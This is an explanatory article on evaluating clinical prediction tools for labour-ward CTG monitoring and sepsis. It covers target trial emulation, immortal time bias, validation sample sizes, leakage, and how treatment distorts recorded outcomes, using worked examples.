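Treatment can match a tool's recommendations even when the tool has no influence, so the rate of agreement does not measure influence. Suppose the software recommends a caesarean in 100 of 1,000 labours, but nobody ever looks at the screen. The doctors operate on 60 of those 100 women because the traces look bad, and on 40 of the other 900. Treatment matches the recommendation in 60 + 860 = 920 labours, or 92%, although the software influenced none of the decisions.

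Disagreement is also hard to interpret. If doctors accept 90% of the recommendations to operate and the hospital carries out 80% of the operations they order, 72% of the women get one. The figure is also 72% if doctors accept 80% and the hospital carries out 90%. More theatre staff might help in the first hospital and more training in the second, but treatment records alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

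Even a correct adherence rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians decide to follow, doesn't determine the effect. Yang and colleagues give an invented example with two equally large groups of patients. The model recommends treatment for everyone. It cuts the risk of harm by 20 percentage points in one group and does nothing in the other. At the first site, clinicians follow the recommendation for 90% of the patients who would benefit and 50% of the rest. At the second site these figures are the other way round. Adherence is 70% at both, but per 100 patients treatment prevents

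- 50 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 9 cases of harm at the first site
- 50 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5 cases at the second.

Evaluators should report adherence separately for different kinds of patient, at least by level of risk. They should also report it by month, because staff who have met dozens of false alarms may stop responding, and the effect in the first month is a different estimand from the effect in the second year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) includes simulations of this alert fatigue and warns that clinicians can change one another's opinion of an algorithm, for better or worse.

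### What the records contain

Yang and colleagues distinguish three situations an evaluator may face. In all three, anyone with the model and its input data can work out afterwards what it recommended or would have recommended.

| Situation | What the evaluator knows about use | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool never used | M is 0 for everyone | How clinicians would respond to it |
| Tool used, use logged | M for each patient | Usually D, so whether the clinician disagreed or the treatment fell through |
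| Tool used, use not logged | Only that the tool was available | Whose care it influenced, and usually D |

If nobody has used the tool, an evaluator can still ask what would happen if clinicians always followed its recommendations. *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy* (2019) sets out such a comparison for Crohn's disease, between the standard of care and a rule that uses predictions to choose one drug or a combination. The comparison assumes strict adherence to the rule. For g₂ or g₄, the evaluator has to use evidence from elsewhere about how clinicians respond to the tool, or assume a response.

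Logs help if they record more than the fact that an alert appeared on a screen. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a sepsis tool that generated 31,591 alerts. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. An entry is good evidence that someone considered the alert, but a missing entry is weaker evidence that nobody did, since a doctor may read an alert and go to the bedside without ever entering an evaluation. The evaluator also cannot simply compare patients whose alerts were answered with the rest, because staff choose which alerts to answer and, as shown below, some patients die before anyone can respond.

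Without logs of the tool's use, the evaluator can't reliably tell which patients' clinicians used it, and shouldn't infer use from agreement between clinicians' decisions and the tool's output. Comparing periods or wards with and without the tool is usually better.

### Target trial emulation

The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins proposed a discipline for studies of existing records. The researcher first writes the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, called the target trial, and then imitates each part of it with the data. The steps are:

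1. Eligibility. Define who could join, using only information available at the moment of joining. *Opportunities, challenges and future perspectives for target trial emulation in critical care* recommends including only patients for whom either strategy is a realistic option, as a real trial would.
2. Strategies. Describe both options in enough detail for a ward to carry them out.
3. Assignment. Chance would assign patients in the target trial. In the records, the researcher classifies them by the care they were getting at the start and adjusts for differences between the groups.
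4. Time zero. Make eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up coincide.
5. Follow-up. State when it ends, and count everything that happens from time zero onwards.
6. Outcome. Say what counts and how the records capture it.
7. Analysis. Compare patients by their group at time zero, whatever happened next, or estimate the effect of sticking to each strategy, which takes more assumptions.

None of this removes confounding, but it does prevent common mistakes that researchers introduce themselves. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies using the target* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, over 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

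### Immortal time bias

Immortal time bias is the mistake most likely to make an alert look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 ward patients trigger an alert, and answering it does not affect survival. In the first three hours, 100 patients die. At three hours, staff answer the alerts of half of the 900 survivors, picked haphazardly. Later, a tenth of the patients in each half die. If the analysis counts the 100 early deaths as unanswered alerts, mortality is 10% among patients whose alerts were answered (45 of 450) and 26% among the rest (145 of 550), even though answering had no effect.

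| | Alert answered | Alert not answered |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 450 | 550 |
| Deaths in the first three hours | 0 | 100 |
| Later deaths | 45 | 45 |
| Share who died | 10.0% | 26.4% |

Answering alerts appears to cut deaths by 62%, although it has no effect. Patients had to survive three hours to be counted in the first column, so that period is "immortal" for them, and all the early deaths fall in the other column. The bias shrinks when fewer patients die early but doesn't vanish. With 20 early deaths instead of 100, the rates would be 10.0% and 13.5%. This smaller gap is perhaps more dangerous because it looks believable.

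Adjusting for age or illness can't fix this, because the two groups in the example were equally ill. The researcher has to avoid classifying patients by what happens after the alert. One method is to clone, censor and weight. The researcher enters two copies of each patient at the time of the alert, one under "answer at three hours" and one under "don't answer". The 100 early deaths then count under both strategies. At three hours, the researcher censors each copy whose patient's care departs from its assigned strategy. The 450 copies remaining under each strategy each get a weight of two, to represent themselves and one censored copy. Deaths come to 100 + 2 × 45 = 190 per 1,000 under both strategies, which correctly shows no effect.

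The weights were easy to calculate in this example because staff picked patients haphazardly. In practice, staff respond to the alerts that worry them, and the method works only if the records contain the reasons for their worry. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* raises this objection and adds that routine care often has no single moment when treated and untreated patients were both candidates for treatment.

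In real data, correcting the error can change the conclusion. Hansford and colleagues describe an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which the biased method gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning a death rate 44% lower with treatment. Emulating a trial gave a hazard ratio of 1.12 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.28), compatible with the result of an actual trial.

In maternity data, the immortal period is time spent still pregnant or still in labour. *Warning of Immortal Time Bias When Studying Drug Safety in Pregnancy* examined 549,082 deliveries in Lombardy, Italy. A woman who takes antibiotics late in pregnancy can't already have given birth, so counting her as exposed from the start makes antibiotics look safer. That method gave a hazard ratio for premature birth of 0.96, while counting exposure only from when it began gave 1.27. Infections can themselves cause premature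 birth, so the second figure doesn't prove that antibiotics do, but the first method hid the association. A labour-ward alert has the same problem, because the fastest emergencies may end in delivery before anyone has logged a response, which would leave some of the worst cases out of the "answered" group.

### A target trial for a labour-ward alert

Suppose a maternity unit has installed alert software in half of its delivery rooms, and midwives in the other rooms read the CTG by eye. The manager wants to know whether to install it in the rest. The protocol could look like this:

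| Component | Target trial | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Women in labour at 36 weeks or later who are starting continuous CTG, with no caesarean planned | The same, using times in the labour record |
| Strategies | Software on, with staff free to disagree with it; or CTG read by eye under the same guideline, with the same staffing and training | Rooms with and without the software |
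| Assignment | By chance | By room when the CTG starts, adjusted for risk factors recorded before then |
| Time zero | Start of continuous CTG | First minute of the stored trace |
| Follow-up | Until 28 days after birth | Maternity, neonatal and death records |
| Outcomes | INFANT's poor outcome for the baby; emergency caesarean; mother's death or admission to intensive care | The same, with a count of missing records |
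| Analysis | Difference in risk between the assigned groups | The same after adjustment, keeping women in their original group if they change rooms |

The age limit and the mother's outcomes come from *Risk-based decision making* (Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2023), which works through predictions for choosing between vaginal birth and caesarean in high-risk pregnancies. Including the mother's outcomes matters because software that prevents acidaemia through many more caesareans might not be worth using.

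Starting follow-up when the CTG begins includes women for whom the software never gives an alert. They matter because one way the software can do harm is by reassuring a midwife who would otherwise have called for help. Starting at the first alert would exclude them, since it would compare only women whose alert staff saw with women in the other rooms whose stored trace would have triggered one.

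The evaluator should adjust for factors such as the mother's age, diabetes, previous births and whether staff induced labour, but not for blood sampling or the length of labour after the CTG started. The software may change those two, so adjusting for them could remove part of its effect. The choice of room may still bias the comparison, because the coordinating midwife may send worrying cases to the rooms with software for reasons that nobody writes down. As in INFANT, staff may also apply what they learn from the software to women in rooms without it.

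### Several alerts in one labour

In this trial, repeated alerts cause no difficulty. Each woman enters once, and every alert during her labour is part of the strategy.

They do cause difficulty if the unit wants to know what a midwife should do when an alert appears, for example whether to call a senior doctor at once or carry on for now. The same choice can then arise several times for one woman. She is eligible at each alert while she is still in labour and nobody has called the doctor. *The early bird in renal rescue* treated eligibility for early dialysis in intensive care this way, counting patients as eligible again at every hour they met the criteria, up to 72 hours.

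The protocol must also define what "carry on for now" means later in the labour. Luijken and colleagues distinguish between ruling out an intervention until birth and declining it now but following usual practice afterwards. Declining it for now is closer to how midwives work, but the estimate then depends on local practice and may not apply in a unit that calls doctors more readily.

The researcher must then decide how to combine first and later alerts. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (Gervasoni, De Bus and colleagues, 2026) sets out three ways of averaging. Suppose 200 women enter at a first alert, half of them first-time mothers, and calling the doctor would prevent harm in 4 per 100. Another 120 entries come from women who reach a second alert without a call. Three quarters of these women are first-time mothers, whose labours tend to be longer. A call at the second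 alert prevents no harm among the first-time mothers but still prevents harm in 4 per 100 of the others, so the average is 1 per 100.

| What the researcher averages | Harm prevented per 100 |
|---|---|
| First alerts only | 4.0 |
| First and second alerts, each counting for half | 2.5 |
| All 320 entries, each counting equally | 2.9 |
| First and second alerts, each counting for half, with the second adjusted to the mix of women at the first | 3.0 |

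All four are correct answers to different questions. The average over all entries is the natural choice for a rule about what to do at any alert, but here it would hide that the second call is useless for most of the women who get one. Reporting the two alerts separately would be better.

Wiener, Latour and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing causal estimands from sequential nested versus single point target trials*, tested the effects of pooling repeated entries on 5,000 simulated groups of 5,000 people with a liver disease. When treatment worked equally well at every stage of the disease, pooling gave the same answer as a trial in which each person entered once. When treatment worked less well in severe disease, the answers differed even after adjustment for confounding, because later entries included more severe cases. Reweighting the pooled entries to match the severity mix at first entry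 removed the difference but lost most of the extra precision that pooling was meant to provide.

Gervasoni and colleagues also advise against summarising such studies with odds ratios, which can vary between entries as the mix of patients changes, even if the treatment works equally well throughout. In their intensive-care data, the odds ratio was 1.68 at the first visit and 5.7 at the second, and the pooled figure of 2.53 described no identifiable group of patients. A difference in risk, such as 4 fewer cases per 100 women, avoids this problem.

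## Testing a tool on past records when the dataset is small

If no hospital has used a tool yet, no patient outcomes can show its effect. An evaluator can still run it on stored records to see which patients it would have flagged and whether they were the ones who came to harm. This method, called retrospective validation, puts no patient at risk, and one hospital can do it alone. But one hospital may have records of only a few dozen babies with acidaemia, and percentages calculated from so few cases look much more certain than they are.

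### How a retrospective validation works

Before looking at any results, the evaluator writes down which patients to include, when in labour the tool makes its prediction, which outcome counts and what the alert threshold is. The evaluator then runs the tool on each record, giving it only the data that staff would have had at that point, and compares its alerts with what happened to the baby.

Ideally the records cover every eligible labour over some period. Because acidaemia is rare, many researchers instead collect affected babies and add a few healthy ones for each. Fogelberg, Wagner Bjurström and colleagues (2026), in *An attempt to improve recognition of fetal acidemia*, did this in southern Sweden to develop new criteria for reading the CTG by eye. They compared 364 babies with acidaemia, mostly a cord pH below 7.05, with 728 who had a pH of at least 7.15 and were in good condition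 soon after birth. The criteria flagged 86% of the affected babies and correctly cleared 78% of the healthy ones. Most babies with a pH between 7.05 and 7.15 were in neither group. These babies are among the most likely to set off false alerts, so the 78% is probably higher than it would be on a ward.

Poor signal can distort the selection too. At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, Breda, Joshi and colleagues (*Predicting Fetal Acidemia Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2026) trained a model only on births with a usable heart-rate signal for 70% of the last half hour. Only vaginal births met that rule, so the training data included no labours that ended in a caesarean, the operation an alert is often meant to hasten. Wong, Shankar and colleagues (*PRISM-CTG*, 2026) dropped stretches of trace with more than half the signal missing when they trained their model, but kept them when they tested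 it. Keeping them in the test is better practice because midwives will have to use the tool on bad traces too.

Outcome data can also be missing, as many cord blood results were in INFANT, and staff may be more likely to test a baby who looks unwell. If the evaluator drops the untested babies, babies with acidaemia may be overrepresented among those who remain. Counting the untested babies as healthy puts some affected babies in the wrong group. *Cardiotocography Modeling via Transfer Entropy Bottleneck to Predict Intrapartum Fetal Deterioration*, a 2025 conference abstract based on 250,000 births, includes in its healthy group some babies with no blood result but a reasonable Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition.

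The test records must not be ones the developers used to build the model. In internal validation, developers set aside some of their own patients, often 30%, and test the model on those. With few patients, they may use cross-validation instead. They divide the patients into five parts, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested it on every part. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning of Fetal Heart Rate Outperforms a Foundation Model* reports such a test on 1,217 women, 59 of whose babies had acidosis, so each fifth contained about 12 affected babies. The AUC averaged 0.704, with a standard deviation of 0.054 between tests. A team that made only one split could easily have reported 0.65 or 0.76.

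External validation tests the tool on patients from another hospital or period, where the monitors, staff and women may differ. This is the test that matters to a hospital considering buying the tool. However, it measures only accuracy, and treatment may already have altered the outcomes that the predictions are compared with.

### An example with 500 labours

Suppose a maternity unit tests a new model on records of 500 past labours, 40 of which ended with acidaemia in the baby. Only about five of 500 ordinary labours would end this way, but the unit deliberately added records of affected babies. The model flags 32 of the 40, and its specificity is 85%.

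| | Acidaemia | No acidaemia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 69 | 101 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 391 | 399 |
| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

The sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 90%, so the unit can't tell whether the model misses a tenth of affected babies or a third.

The positive predictive value is 32 out of 101, or 32%. A manager who reads that one alert in three is correct might well buy the tool. But this figure depends on how common acidaemia is among the women tested:

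PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of babies affected. In the stored labours p is 8%. On a ward where p is 1%, 10,000 births produce 80 true alerts and 1,485 false ones, and the predictive value falls to about 5%. The model hasn't changed at all. If sensitivity and specificity were both at the bottom of their confidence intervals, the predictive value would be about 3%, and if both were at the top, about 7%.

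Studies with a realistic mix of babies give similar values. The 2026 review *Predicting Intrapartum Acidemia* describes a model by Cahill and colleagues, based on 149 babies with acidaemia and 8,431 without. The model had an AUC of 0.76, a sensitivity of 73.5% and a predictive value of 4%.

The stored labours are nearly useless for judging how well the model predicts serious harm. INFANT's planners expected serious harm in 3 per 1,000 labours. At that rate, 500 ordinary labours would include 1.5 cases on average, with a 22% chance of none. Adding the 40 babies with acidaemia helps somewhat, but even if every harmed baby had acidaemia, only about 12 of the 40 would be harmed. If the model flagged 10 of those 12, its true sensitivity could still be between 55% and 95%.

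### How many patients are enough

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, drew repeated samples from a large dataset to see how the apparent accuracy of six published models varied with sample size. They concluded that an external validation needs at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. If 1% of babies have acidaemia, finding that many cases would take 10,000 to 20,000 ordinary labours. The unit in the example has 40 affected babies, fewer than half the minimum.

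Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show that a small validation study can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. They took a model that predicts deterioration in patients with covid-19, assumed its predictions were perfectly calibrated, and simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each. About 43 patients in each study deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across studies.

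Riley and colleagues consider the 100 and 200 rules only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the mix of patients. They recommend deciding how narrow each measure's confidence interval should be, calculating the sample size required for each, and using the largest. For the covid-19 model, estimating the AUC required 347 patients and estimating the ratio of observed to predicted cases required 423. Estimating the calibration slope required 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. This slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly, and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

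For the ratio of observed to predicted cases, the formula is

n = (1 − p) / (p × SE²)

where p is again the share of patients with the outcome and SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. An interval of about 0.9 to 1.1 around a ratio of 1 requires an SE of 0.051. In *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of risk prediction in ovarian cancer surgery, this method gave 18,839 patients for an outcome that affects 2%. At 1% it gives about 38,000.

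A unit interested mainly in sensitivity needs fewer. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points either way, it needs

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 affected babies.

A ward with 3,000 monitored births a year would take about eight years to collect 24,600 traces, but it doesn't have to process them all. To keep the work manageable, it can take every affected baby and a random sample of the others, then weight the sample so that it represents all the births. This sampling raises the share of affected babies from 1% to 8%, so without the weights the predictive value would be distorted and the ward couldn't check calibration properly.

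Often the dataset already exists and its size is fixed. Riley and colleagues advise that, before obtaining it, evaluators calculate how wide the confidence intervals will be. If the intervals will be too wide to support a decision, the evaluator can combine records from several hospitals.

### Overfitting

A machine-learning model can fit chance patterns in its training data as well as real ones. If four of the affected babies happened to be born to women with a low platelet count, the model may link low platelets to higher risk, which will make its predictions less accurate for new patients. This is called overfitting, and it is worst when there are many possible predictors and few patients.

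*Multicenter validation of a machine learning model for predicting intrapartum high fever* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for women who have developed a fever after an epidural or similar pain relief in labour. It predicts whether the fever will reach 38.5°C. The data came from three hospitals in Chengdu, China. The AUC was 0.771 on the 417 women from two hospitals used for training, 0.716 on women set aside from those two hospitals, and 0.674 on 151 women at the third. Overfitting would produce a steady fall like this, but only 41 women at the third hospital had a high fever, so the confidence interval there runs from 0.578, not much better than guessing, to 0.770, about the same as in training.

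Liu and colleagues had 23 candidate predictors and planned for at least ten women per predictor, or 230. The traditional rule requires ten patients *with the outcome* per predictor, and their training data had only 130 such women. Newer methods require even more patients. By the calculations in *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a model with 25 predictors and an AUC of 0.7 needs 1,737 patients if half have the outcome and 2,690 if a fifth do. A third of the women in Chengdu had the outcome, which is between those two rates.

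Choosing the alert threshold on the test data is a milder form of the same mistake. With 40 affected babies, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points of sensitivity, so an evaluator who sees two babies just under the threshold can lower it and report 85% instead of 80%. The next 40 affected babies will have different scores, so the improvement may not recur. The evaluator should fix the threshold beforehand, or choose it on one set of records and report the results on another.

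A common method, which Liu and colleagues used, picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In 10,000 births with 100 affected babies, one percentage point of sensitivity is one affected baby, while one percentage point of specificity is 99 false alerts. The method therefore treats one missed baby as exactly as bad as 99 false alerts, even if ward staff would weigh them differently.

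Fogelberg and colleagues chose their criteria partly by how strongly each pattern was associated with acidaemia in their 1,092 births, then measured the criteria's sensitivity and specificity on the same births. They say the criteria need testing on new data before anyone considers using them.

### Leakage

Leakage happens when information about the answers in the test data reaches the model. In CTG research, it can happen when researchers cut long recordings into short pieces. Wong, Shankar and colleagues cut theirs into 20-minute windows and got about 753,000 windows from 51,336 pregnancies, or nearly 15 per pregnancy. If a researcher divides windows like these randomly into training and test sets, almost every baby in the test set will also have windows in the training set. The model can then do well by recognising a particular baby's heart-rate pattern, which won't help it with a new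 baby. To prevent this, researchers have to keep all of a woman's recordings on the same side of the split. Wong, Shankar and colleagues tested their model on recordings from a later period and from other countries.

Many researchers, including Fogelberg and colleagues, analyse mainly the last hour of the trace before birth. That hour can be identified only after the birth, so staff on the ward can't tell when it has begun. A tool that detects trouble only in the final hour may do so too late for staff to act. A tool used on the ward would also run throughout labour, which gives it many more chances to raise a false alert. If it had a specificity of 85% in each hour and the hours were independent, 73% of healthy babies would set off at least one alert in eight hours. Hours of the same labour resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 15%.

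### Subgroups

Suppose the manager asks whether the tool works as well for women with diabetes. If a tenth of the 40 affected babies had mothers with diabetes, the answer depends on four babies. A tool that really catches 80% of affected babies in every group has an 18% chance of missing at least two of those four. If the unit looks at five separate groups of this size, the tool has a 63% chance of missing at least half of the affected babies in one or more of them.

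Even much larger datasets can have too few cases in some subgroups. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, but only 54 of the stays with sepsis were in the youngest age group. The model flagged 35% of those 54, compared with 62% of all stays with sepsis. The interval around the 35% runs from about 24% to 49%, so the model almost certainly does worse in young patients, but how much worse is unclear. The smallest racial group had 77 cases, and the differences in sensitivity between racial groups were well within what chance would produce. This is weak evidence of fairness, because a comparison with so few cases could easily miss a real difference.

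### Two checklists

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, whether the models use regression or machine learning. It updates TRIPOD, which already required researchers to explain how they arrived at their sample size and recommended that they report calibration. Readers of such studies can use PROBAST+AI to judge whether the choice of patients, the predictors, the outcome or the analysis could have biased the result.

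A study can satisfy TRIPOD+AI and still be poor, because the checklist covers only reporting. For example, a researcher who states that the test set had 25 affected babies has reported the sample size well, but a reader using PROBAST+AI should conclude that 25 is too few.

### Accuracy of CTG models on new data

CTG researchers now train their models on very large archives, but many still run their external test on the same small public dataset of 552 recordings from the Czech Republic. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning of Fetal Heart Rate Outperforms a Foundation Model* reports 29 cases of acidosis in that dataset. With 29 cases, an AUC of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.81.

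*A Foundation Model Approach for Fetal Stress Prediction During Labor* (2026) summarises two earlier models that their developers tested on the Czech recordings. Ogasawara and colleagues built theirs on data from their own institution, and Petrozziello and colleagues used data from more than 35,000 births in Oxford. *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study* reports on 22,522 deliveries at 14 hospitals, with external tests at three of them.

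| Model | AUC on the developers' own data | AUC on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Ogasawara and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.68 (Czech set) |
| Petrozziello and colleagues | 0.81 | about 0.75 (Czech set) |
| Nationwide multicentre study | 0.880 | 0.862, 0.895 and 0.862 (three hospitals) |

The first two models' scores fell by 0.05 and about 0.06. Falls like these are common when a model is tested on new patients, but the Czech set had so few affected babies that either fall could be due to chance.

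The nationwide model held up much better, probably partly because it had data from many hospitals. It also appears to predict whether the trace is abnormal, rather than the baby's cord blood pH. That is an easier task, because a trace contains everything needed to grade it, whereas a baby's condition at birth also depends on things the monitor doesn't record. The 0.88 therefore doesn't show that this model would predict acidaemia better than the Oxford one.

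A 2024 deep-learning study started from 124,777 CTG files and still used the Czech set for external testing. Wong, Shankar and colleagues trained PRISM-CTG on more than 250,000 hours of recordings, nearly all from before labour. They tested it externally on the 552 Czech recordings and 450 from France, and its accuracy was on average 2.76% better than other methods' on one set and 8.62% better on the other. With test sets this small, the 2.76% difference could well be due to chance.

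Training datasets have become much larger, but the usual external test still depends on a few dozen affected babies. Because the Czech dataset is public, many teams have tried many models on it, so some of the best published results will be partly due to chance. A hospital choosing between two CTG tools would learn more from testing both on several thousand consecutive labours of its own than from their rankings on the Czech recordings.

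### Ruling a tool out

Retrospective validation is most useful when the result is bad. If a tool doesn't flag the patients who come to harm, its alerts can't help them, however well staff respond. A small dataset may be enough to show this. If the model in the example had caught only 12 of the 40 babies with acidaemia, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 18% to 45%, and the unit could reject the model at that threshold without collecting more data.

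The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using to warn of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), so a small sample can't explain the poor result. At a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 12% involved sepsis. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709.

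Of the sepsis patients the model identified, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases, a figure easily mistaken for the model's sensitivity. An alert might have helped these patients, but the hospital would have had about 38 flagged stays for each of them. An Epic spokesperson drew a more favourable conclusion from the same number, telling TechTarget that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is a fair point about the model's potential, but it assumes staff would have picked out those 183 from nearly 7,000 alerts.

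Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. According to the University of Michigan, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected to the company's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, rather than to its calculations. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. This is close to leakage because a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model gets credit for warning of something the doctor has already noticed. Results elsewhere were similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and got an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

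Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in live use at four US health systems, with 227,091 patient visits, and was reported under TRIPOD+AI. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

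The 60% sensitivity also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%. Even so, the second version is clearly better than the first, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025.

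The model's measured accuracy depends on what the evaluator counts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues, who tested the untuned version, first used only the highest score from each hospital stay, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. When they checked hour by hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated silencing the tool for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They think early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

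Wong, Currey and colleagues also analysed individual scores, with a 12-hour window, and their AUCs fell only to between 0.75 and 0.85. Local tuning may explain part of the difference. An evaluator of a labour-ward tool that continuously updates its risk estimate should report both kinds of figure, since midwives receive alerts one at a time.

A hospital can also use past records to rule out a tool by comparing it with a cheaper one. In the Yale data, Edelson and colleagues set the Epic Deterioration Index and NEWS to thresholds of similar sensitivity. The Epic index raised alerts for 6,170 more patients than NEWS and caught 370 fewer of those who deteriorated. At those thresholds, NEWS is the better choice however much a correct alert helps a patient or a false alert harms one.

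## Why accuracy on past records does not show an effect on outcomes

With more records, a hospital could measure a model's accuracy more precisely, but it still could not tell whether the model helps patients. A maternity unit with records of ten million labours could measure a tool's sensitivity almost exactly. But the outcome of each labour depended partly on what staff did at the time, and the records do not show what staff would have done with the tool.

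### How treatment changes the recorded outcome

A baby's heart rate drops during labour and stays low. The doctor performs a caesarean, and the baby has a normal cord pH, though another half hour of labour would have led to acidaemia. An evaluator later runs a new tool on the stored heart-rate trace, and it raises an alert. The evaluator sees the normal pH and counts the alert as a false alarm, although the alert was correct and the pH was normal only because the doctor intervened.

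In a hypothetical set of 10,000 births, 100 babies would develop acidaemia if nobody intervened. The tool flags 80 of these 100 and 990 other babies. Staff working without the tool noticed the danger to some of the 80 and prevented acidaemia in 30.

| | If nobody had intervened | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Babies with acidaemia | 100 | 70 |
| Flagged, with acidaemia | 80 | 50 |
| Flagged, without acidaemia | 990 | 1,020 |
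| Sensitivity | 80% | 71% |
| Specificity | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 7.5% | 4.7% |

The same tool would look worse still at a hospital with quicker doctors.

The treatment paradox limited *External validation of QUiPP App in three independent European cohorts*, a test of an app that predicts premature birth. A short cervix is a strong warning sign, so doctors who find one may give progesterone. This prevents some premature births, which makes a short cervix look less predictive than it is.

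Cardiotocography (CTG) studies often ignore the possibility that treatment prevented the outcome they measure. Çetinkaya Demir and Orhaner (2026), in *Association of Intrapartum Cardiotocography Findings with Umbilical Arterial Blood Gas Parameters*, studied 162 caesareans for suspected fetal distress at a Turkish hospital. In 150 of them the baby's pH was 7.20 or higher, and they count all 150 as false positives, which gives a predictive value of 7.4%. That is correct if none of the operations prevented a low pH, but the value would be 100% if the operation prevented one in all 150 cases. The true value is surely nearer 7.4%, but we can't tell how near from cord blood results alone.

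A Spanish study of 378 babies, *Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Acidemia Using Electronic Fetal Monitoring Recording Parameters*, concludes that its model could prevent 46% of unnecessary caesareans while missing 5% of babies with acidaemia. This follows only if the babies whose caesareans the model would have cancelled would also have been well without the operation.

The distortion isn't always large. Fogelberg and colleagues acknowledge that early delivery probably created some apparent false positives in their study, and their data give a rough upper limit on the effect. Of their 728 healthy babies, 57 had a caesarean or instrumental birth. Even if the criteria had flagged all 57 and each of those births had prevented acidaemia, leaving them out would raise the specificity only from 77.9% to 84.5%. This limit doesn't account for gentler measures, such as turning the mother on her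 side or stopping a drug that strengthens contractions.

### Models that rate dangerous patterns as safe

Training a model on such records can cause more harm than testing one on them. In the next example, staff nearly always deliver the baby promptly when they see a severe heart-rate pattern and rarely do so when they see a mild one.

| | Severe pattern | Mild pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Labours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
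| Risk of acidaemia if labour continues | 30% | 6% |
| Prompt deliveries | 950 | 100 |
| Risk after prompt delivery | 2% | 2% |
| Recorded cases after prompt delivery | 19 | 2 |
| Recorded cases after labour continued | 15 | 54 |
| Risk the model learns | 3.4% | 5.6% |

The model ranks the mild pattern as more dangerous than the severe one. It will pass a test on new patients from the same hospital, because babies with the severe pattern did do better under that hospital's care. As *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* explains, a model that ignores later treatment estimates the risk under whatever treatment the patients in its training data received. More records of the same kind would make the 3.4% estimate for the severe pattern more precise, but it would still be the risk under that treatment. A doctor who takes the 3.4% as a reason to wait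 exposes the baby to a risk of 30%.

### Estimating the risk without treatment

The simplest partial remedy is to record why staff intervened. The public Czech dataset has 46 caesareans, and in 24 of them the baby had no abnormal result and the dataset gives no reason for the operation. *Modelling Segmented Cardiotocography Time-Series Signals Using One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) assumes that all 24 were done out of genuine concern for the baby, but acknowledges that this could not be checked. If reasons were recorded, an evaluator could separate operations for suspected distress from those for other reasons, such as the baby's position, and report the tool's accuracy with and without them. This works only if the recorded reasons are the real ones, and it still wouldn't show which babies the operation saved.

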